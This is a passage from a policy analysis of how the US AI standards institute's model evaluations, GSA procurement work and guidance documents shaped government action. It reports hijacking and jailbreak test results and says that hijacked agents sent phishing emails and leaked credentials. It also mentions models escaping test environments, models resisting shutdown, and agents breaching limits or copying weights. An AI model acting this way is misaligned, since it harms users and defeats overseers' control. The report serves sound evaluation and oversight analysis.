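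A law requiring the institute to publish its findings and name the agencies that received them could also make its influence easier to check. In August, members of Congress asked why the institute had stopped publishing its assessments. Neither bill appears to have become law by the end of November 2026.

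## The US institute's tests of Chinese models

The US institute published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025, nearly four months after the Commerce Department added rival countries' AI to the institute's duties. It published at least five more over the next year. These evaluations are among the institute's most detailed public findings, so if its testing shaped American policy, decisions about Chinese AI should show some sign of it. But several states, and parts of the Commerce Department itself, had banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek from government devices months before the first evaluation.

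### What Commerce claimed

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the results show "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". He added that his department would secure American leadership in AI by setting standards, driving innovation and protecting the country. In a social media post quoted by Tom's Hardware (2025), he warned of the security risks of letting adversaries control AI.

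Lutnick used the evaluation to make a policy argument for using American AI. He did not claim that it had changed a decision, or name a ban, bill or purchasing rule that it would support. He began by crediting President Trump's AI Action Plan for the evaluation, so the only influence he described was the White House's on the institute.

### The first results

The institute compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (sets of standard tasks), some public and some built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in cyber security and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

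DeepSeek's models did particularly badly on security. One set of tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker uses malicious instructions to try to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those running on the American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over login details. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

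The institute found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. All these models are now old, so the results reflect the market of autumn 2025.

Lutnick summed up the evaluation as showing that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That is a fair description of the cyber results, but less so of the rest. A table that CAISI published in December 2025 gives scores on eight capability benchmarks for V3.1 and for gpt-oss, the one American model in the comparison that anyone could download. V3.1 scored higher on six, and gpt-oss on the two cyber benchmarks. On the software engineering benchmark, V3.1 scored 54.8% and gpt-oss 42.6%. A company that wanted to run a model on its own computers could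 reasonably have preferred DeepSeek for its performance, though perhaps not for its security.

### The later evaluations

| Published | Model and developer | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, DeepSeek | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | Best Chinese model at its release, but a modest advance on V3.1 |
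| 1 May 2026 | V4 Pro, DeepSeek | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2, Z.ai | Similar to an American model from six months earlier |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | Better than GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks, well below the best American models |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3, Z.ai | Most cyber-capable open-weight model |

The December evaluation complicated the finding on propaganda by showing that results varied with language. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party talking points in the institute's test when tested in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528. It agreed with 7% in English and fewer in Spanish and Arabic. An American official worried about censorship would therefore need to know which language people would use.

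CAISI (2026) first reported a gap in months in its V4 Pro evaluation. To calculate it, the institute used a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. The institute gave each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumed that the model's chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

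On the institute's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The same evaluation reversed the earlier finding on cost. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, it cost between 53% less and 41% more.

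CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed of the 2026 evaluations. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the flags on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview captured 57.2%. GLM-5.2 did much better on security than DeepSeek had a year earlier. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that the institute tried against it succeeded.

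GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. The model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which testers asked it to build an attack without stating a malicious purpose. The institute added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals altogether.

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together and published the results within a week of its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones, the British institute's simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run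 code of its choice on the target, whereas the best American models did so on about half of the 41 tasks.

The Kimi K3 assessment came four days before 27 July, the date by which Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model. That was early enough for the UK and US governments to warn businesses, although neither had an obvious way to stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model. No public record shows that either government acted on the results in those four days.

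The institute's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared on 17 September. Its main finding comes from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). They reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in their own simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had reason to publicise this, but the institute had already found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2.

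The institute published two assessments of Chinese models in July and another in September, so the Associated Press report that it had stopped publishing its research does not hold for its work on Chinese models. The complaint may have been mainly about American models, since the publications NIST lists for the past year do not appear to include a separate evaluation of one. If there is none, the public can check the institute's findings on Chinese models much more easily than its findings on the American models it tests under voluntary agreements.

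### Criticism of the comparisons

Tom's Hardware pointed out that the 2025 evaluation left out DeepSeek's newest model, V3.2. This doesn't weaken the evaluation much, because DeepSeek had released V3.2 in experimental form only a day before the institute published its results.

The framing is a more serious problem, because an evaluator that treats one side as an adversary from the start invites doubts about its choice of tests. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) picked out the phrase "adversary AI". In NIST's announcement the phrase comes from Lutnick, but the word "adversary" also appears in the description of the institute's duties. NIST's pages on the later evaluations are more neutral and do not quote Lutnick.

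The Chinese developers' own figures are much more favourable. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier, not eight. The institute replied that it had committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked tests that made V4 Pro look bad. It also used some private tests. A developer may have trained its model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate the scores.

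The institute's methods answer the charge that it picked tests after seeing the results, but they do not show whether it picked a good set. V4 Pro came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks, those covering science, mathematics and one kind of software engineering. It trailed by 33 to 39 points on the other three.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
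| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School mathematics competition | 96% | 96% |

The eight-month gap therefore probably depends heavily on a few tests, two of which the institute built itself. There is a good argument for giving these tests weight, because leading models now do so well on the mathematics tests that their scores barely differ. But a single figure in months is more useful for comparing national progress than for choosing a model for a particular job. An agency that wanted help with scientific questions would learn more from the individual scores.

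How the institute handled safeguards also affects what the comparisons mean. For GLM-5.2's capability tests, it switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models to measure the most they could do, then switched it back on to test how well they resisted misuse. Both choices are sensible, and the institute disclosed them, but an ordinary customer cannot buy the American models in the form that produced the highest cyber scores.

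The institute made some effort to be fair to Z.ai. It reproduced the company's scores on two benchmarks to rule out a faulty setup, and it used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics. Without that prompt, scores were 5% to 10% lower.

Two independent estimates do not suggest that the US institute exaggerated the American lead in cyber. The methods differ, but neither estimate found a smaller lead than the institute did. The institute judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute agreed on narrow cyber tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it matched GLM-5.2 with a model from November 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

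### Restrictions before and after the first evaluation

American governments had started restricting DeepSeek within days of its sudden rise to popularity in January 2025. The table lists some of the main decisions and proposals on Chinese AI developers, along with one later use of the evaluation in Congress.

| Date | Decision or proposal | Before or after the first evaluation | Cites the evaluation? |
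|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Commerce puts Zhipu, now Z.ai, on its export-control list | Before | Impossible |
| 31 January 2025 | Texas bans DeepSeek from state devices | Before | Impossible |
| February 2025 | New York and Virginia ban it from state devices | Before | Impossible |
| February 2025 | House members propose a ban on federal devices | Before | Impossible |
| March 2025 | Reuters reports that Commerce bureaus have banned it from their devices | Before | Impossible |
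| June 2025 | Members of Congress propose barring agencies from using AI from rival countries | Before | Impossible |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan asks for evaluations of Chinese models | Before | Impossible |
| December 2025 | Annual defence act tells the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems | After | No reported citation |
| June 2026 | Senator's letter about the institute | After | Yes, but not a decision |

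The evaluation came too late to have led to the state bans or to the ban inside the Commerce Department, which department officials imposed about six months before Lutnick announced the results. Those officials might have seen early test results in private, but the institute was not told to study rival countries' models until June.

Zhipu's case is similar. The US put Zhipu on its export-control list, formally the Entity List, about 18 months before the institute's first report on a Zhipu model. The list restricts what American companies may sell to the organisations on it. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens*, suggested that American companies might consider the listing before sending data through Z.ai's services, but it does not forbid them to download the model.

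The defence act is the later decision most likely to have drawn on the evaluation. Congress passed it less than three months after the institute reported that DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack and jailbreak. The link is still match only, because many politicians already wanted a ban. Drafts of the act had been moving through Congress since the summer, so comparing the versions from before and after 30 September would help to test the link. If the DeepSeek provision was in the earlier drafts, the evaluation cannot have put it there, though it may have helped to keep it in.

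The evaluation could also support renewing or extending an older ban, for instance if a state added Moonshot and Z.ai to a list that began with DeepSeek. But it addresses only some of the reasons for these bans. Officials in early 2025 worried largely about DeepSeek's app sending users' data to China. For its July 2026 report, the institute tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro by running downloaded copies on its own servers instead of using the developers' online services. Those tests can show that a model is easy to manipulate, but not what a company in China does with the data it receives.

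The only citation in the table is a footnote to the DeepSeek evaluation in the letter from Senator Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina. He sent copies of the letter to the Treasury Secretary, the director of the NSA and Lutnick, among others. He argued that the country's capacity to evaluate frontier AI would become more critical as more industries adopted the technology. The citation shows that the evaluation had reached Congress and that a senator found it useful. It does not count as attributed uptake, because a letter from one senator is not a government decision.

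### Whether policy shaped the tests

The evidence that policy influenced the evaluations is much stronger than the evidence for the reverse. NIST wrote that the DeepSeek evaluation "responds to" the Action Plan, which directed the institute to study and publish evaluations of frontier models from China. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, said the Trump administration had ordered the comparison. If a government department had cited the institute's work this clearly as its reason for acting, the claim would count as attributed uptake.

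The plan also influenced what the institute measured. It specifically called for testing whether Chinese models followed Communist Party talking points, and the institute did so in both of its 2025 evaluations. The institute also had to assess the adoption of foreign AI, which is why it counted downloads.

By 2026 the institute seems to have had more freedom, or at least different priorities. Its published results for V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not include a censorship test, although the Action Plan still asked for one. They focus on capabilities, and the last two mostly cover cyber attacks and safeguards. The British institute, which the plan does not bind, joined the work on Kimi K3. Mythos Preview's release in April had made cyber capabilities urgent in both countries, and this probably explains the change better than any instruction about China.

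Some of the institute's later results weakened the general case against foreign AI that Lutnick had drawn from its first evaluation. In May 2026 the institute reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than the comparable American model, and in July it reported that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack the institute tried. The administration ordered the tests of Chinese models, but the publication of these findings is some evidence that it let the institute report what it found.

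## American guidance documents and federal purchasing

The US institute's evaluations of Chinese models could steer a federal buyer away from a product. In March 2026 the institute also agreed to work with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts and runs shared services for other federal agencies, to help federal buyers test products they were considering. According to NIST, the agreement "will support AI evaluation at the stage of federal procurement". A contract can make an otherwise voluntary test method compulsory for the seller. If the institute does influence purchasing, there should be written evidence, because the government has to tell sellers what it requires.

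### The agreement with GSA

The agreement concerns USAi, a platform that GSA launched in August 2025 so that federal staff could try AI models before their agencies bought one. In NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the institute promised to help GSA work out how to evaluate models' performance, security and functionality in the everyday work of federal employees. The two agencies also planned guidelines for testing a model before deployment and tools for checking it afterwards. GSA added that the institute would help it choose and interpret benchmarks, and that the partners would write checklists for other agencies.

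GSA's administrator, Edward Forst, said the partnership "gives agencies the tools they need", but the tools were still only planned on the day of the announcement. Both agencies presented the agreement as carrying out Trump's AI Action Plan. The institute was joining work GSA had already started, since USAi had included an "AI Evaluation Suite" from its launch.

Few details have emerged since. A GSA spokesman did not respond when FedScoop asked, for *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, how GSA evaluated models and whether it would publish the results. In May Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, described a dashboard on which agencies could rerun tests and see, for example, how likely a model was to disclose information it shouldn't. But GSA had not recommended how often agencies should check whether a model's performance was getting worse. Whitman said in FedScoop's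 *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions* that any advice would be "kind of a platitude" until GSA knew how an agency was using the model.

The institute was also still working on the problem. The same month, Stevie Bergman, its head of applied systems, said that "we need to figure out how to equip" organisations to choose between AI systems, according to GovCIO Media (2026). The agreement was less than two months old, so this was not evidence of failure.

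By October GSA was charging agencies for USAi. Ryan Palmer, who leads its AI architecture, promoted the service by saying that GSA handled "most of the boring work", including testing. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) does not mention the institute in its report of his remarks. Palmer was selling GSA's service and had little reason to discuss its advisers, so the omission doesn't show that the institute had done nothing.

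The agreement gives the institute a named role. The agreement's promised effect on purchasing is graded "no public trace", because neither agency appears to have published its text or any of the planned checklists. The agencies have had only eight months to design tests, try them out and write guidance, so the grade could soon change. It would become "recorded contribution" if a published USAi checklist credited the institute, and "attributed uptake" if an agency chose or rejected a model because of a test the institute had helped design.

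The most prominent product decision in these reports was a governmentwide ban on Anthropic, which FedScoop referred to in March. The ban followed a dispute between the company and the Pentagon, apparently about whether the government could use Anthropic's technology for "any lawful Government purpose", not about how its models had performed in tests.

### GSA's contract terms

While setting up the partnership, GSA was writing a standard clause for AI contracts. It released a first draft in March 2026, revised it in June and issued the final version on 28 September, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The clause took effect on 19 October and will remain policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. It applies when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and will handle government data.

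The contract term closest to the institute's work gives the government the right to run automated assessments of a contractor's model. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the list of what the government may check, which includes "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content". GSA could use the institute's methods for some of these checks. However, the draft GSA published before announcing the partnership already included this right. The list also has little in common with the performance, security and functionality tests the partners described. FedScoop could not tell whether the USAi tests would look for ideological bias.

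The clause refers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing AI risks that NIST published in January 2023, before the institute existed. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), contractors must pass certain requirements on to subcontractors that handle government data while doing work described in an appendix to the framework. GSA's use of the appendix to define which subcontractors the clause covers shows that NIST's terminology is useful to other agencies, but it is not evidence of the institute's influence.

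Other sources of the clause are easier to identify. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), took its definition of American AI systems from a White House budget office memorandum. GSA then dropped an outright ban on foreign AI components after industry complained. It received more than 75 comments over the summer. Will noticed that one new definition in the final clause resembled a proposal by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist at George Washington University. GSA said the revised clause reflected its engagement with stakeholders.

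Published accounts of the clause do not describe a similar contribution by the institute, so the right to assess models is match only. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors must also disclose whether a model has been modified at a foreign government's request. That requirement is match only too. The institute's tests of Chinese models could support such a rule, but GSA has not connected the two in any reported statement.

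### The AI 800 series

The institute's own guidance appears mainly in a NIST series called AI 800. The table includes a related draft from November 2026, which NIST numbered differently.

| Document | Subject | Last known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Managing the risk that people misuse powerful models | Second draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | Draft, January 2026 |
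| AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of test results | Published |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after deployment | Published |
| AI 800-5 | Responses to the consultation on AI agents | Published, 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring how much AI adds to what people can do | Draft, November 2026 |

The three published documents are an argument about statistics, a review of current practice and a summary of other people's comments. They may be useful to an agency's technical staff, but a lawmaker would find little in them to turn into a requirement. The first two documents recommend practices, which would be easier to turn into requirements, but NIST issued both as drafts and appears never to have finished the first.

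The institute published the first draft of AI 800-1 in July 2024 to carry out a section of Biden's executive order on AI, according to a Federal Register notice reproduced by FR Tracker. Comments on the second draft opened on 15 January 2025, and Trump revoked the order five days later. The institute still accepted comments until 15 March, the deadline it had set in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends on that date and lists the document's status as "in consultation".

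The revocation of the executive order and the institute's change of priorities that June probably both contributed to the delay. If so, AI 800-1 is another case of the White House influencing the institute's work, first by asking for the guidance and then by removing the reason to finish it.

Outsiders did affect the second draft. The institute said in the notice that it had made changes in response to public comments. The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and research organisations, wrote that NIST had "adopted many of our recommendations". Other people may have made the same recommendations, so the alliance could be overstating its influence. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital rights group, was pleased that the new draft was more explicit about its limited scope. It pointed out that the guidelines do not help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination.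 They would therefore be of little use for the bias checks in GSA's clause.

AI 800-2 is more relevant to purchasing. NIST invited comments from procurement specialists as well as people who run evaluations, and the draft discusses when automated tests are more or less useful than other kinds. A buyer could use this advice to decide how much to trust a seller's scores. The institute does not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders will have trouble seeing who influenced any final version.

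Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, offered companies a legal defence if they followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and met other conditions. A Texas law passed in 2025 similarly helps companies that follow NIST's companion guide on generative AI. NIST issued both documents under its own name, and neither belongs to the AI 800 series. The laws therefore show that legislators trust NIST, which has written technical standards for decades, but not that they rely on the institute.

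The institute could claim a similar effect only if a law or agency policy used one of its own documents, and even then the wording would matter. A legislature that required companies to follow AI 800-1 would give the institute's advice legal force, while an agency's listing it as further reading would show only that someone there knew about it. Grading the series would require searching state statutes and federal agency policies for each document by name and number. Legislators are unlikely to base a legal duty on an unfinished draft, but they could borrow its ideas without citing it.

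### The consultation on AI agents

On 8 January 2026 the institute also published a request for information on the security of AI agents in the Federal Register (2026), saying that responses "may inform" its evaluations and technical guidelines. Such a consultation can show how companies and campaigners influence the institute, but it is evidence of the institute's influence on government only if another agency then acts on the result.

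The institute's staff summarised the responses in AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). They found wide agreement that agents create new security threats and that security worries were holding back their adoption. Commenters also broadly agreed that familiar cyber security principles still applied but would need adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

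Groups with different interests wanted some of the same things. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, argued in *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) that clear security guidance would help defenders use agents to find flaws in software. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, cited research on models that resist being shut down, but it also expected the public and businesses to adopt agents more readily once developers had dealt with the deeper security problems.

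| What commenters asked for | What followed | Evidence that the responses led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | AI Agent Standards Initiative, February 2026 | Launched before comments closed |
| Practical guidance | Ten practices for handling incidents, October 2026 | No reported citation |
| Information-sharing | Voluntary reporting of incidents and near misses, in the same document | No reported citation |

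The institute had evidently decided to promote standards before it read all the responses, though these could still have changed the details. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* said the programme would support industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agents' security and identity. It also invited people to inform the programme by responding to the request, which was open until 9 March.

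The October guidance is a closer match. The institute published it jointly with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks. The guidance is for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take and breaches the limits its operator has set. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the recommendations in detail:

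- Give agents access only to what they need for the task, and let them connect only to an approved list of network addresses.
- Watch for ways an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned).
- Plant decoys that reveal when an agent has gone beyond its limits.
- Prepare shutdown policies, and confirm that monitoring and containment work before restarting an agent.
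- Report control incidents and near misses voluntarily to the institute and the NSA.

The first recommendation applies an old security principle to agents, the kind of adaptation commenters had wanted. But many commenters were concerned about adoption, and the document would be more useful to a laboratory testing an unreleased model than to a business installing an ordinary office agent.

Other sources for the guidance are better documented than the consultation. NIST said it based the guidance on its general advice on incident response, and described it as a step towards one of the Action Plan's recommendations. It also credited feedback from a task group in its AI consortium, and had separately organised a workshop on AI incidents to "inform future guidelines". CyberScoop, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, noted that the guidance followed a summer in which several companies had disclosed that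 their models had escaped test environments. Those escapes explain the focus on testing better than the January request does. By the standard applied to the institute's own claims, the link between the responses and the October guidance is match only.

The institute's contribution to the guidance is on record, since two other federal agencies put their names to the document. This is stronger evidence of influence on the government than anything yet published under the GSA agreement. It does not show which agency proposed which of the ten practices, and companies are free to ignore them all.

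The practices also appeared too late to be the source of GSA's rule on incidents. GSA's clause, issued 18 days earlier, already required contractors to report security incidents affecting a covered model within 72 hours if government data might be at risk. Staff at the two agencies could have discussed the subject privately, but 72-hour deadlines are common in cyber security rules, so this one is little evidence of where GSA got it. The institute's definition of a control incident is much more distinctive, so the borrowing would be easy to recognise if GSA used that definition in its promised formal rulemaking.
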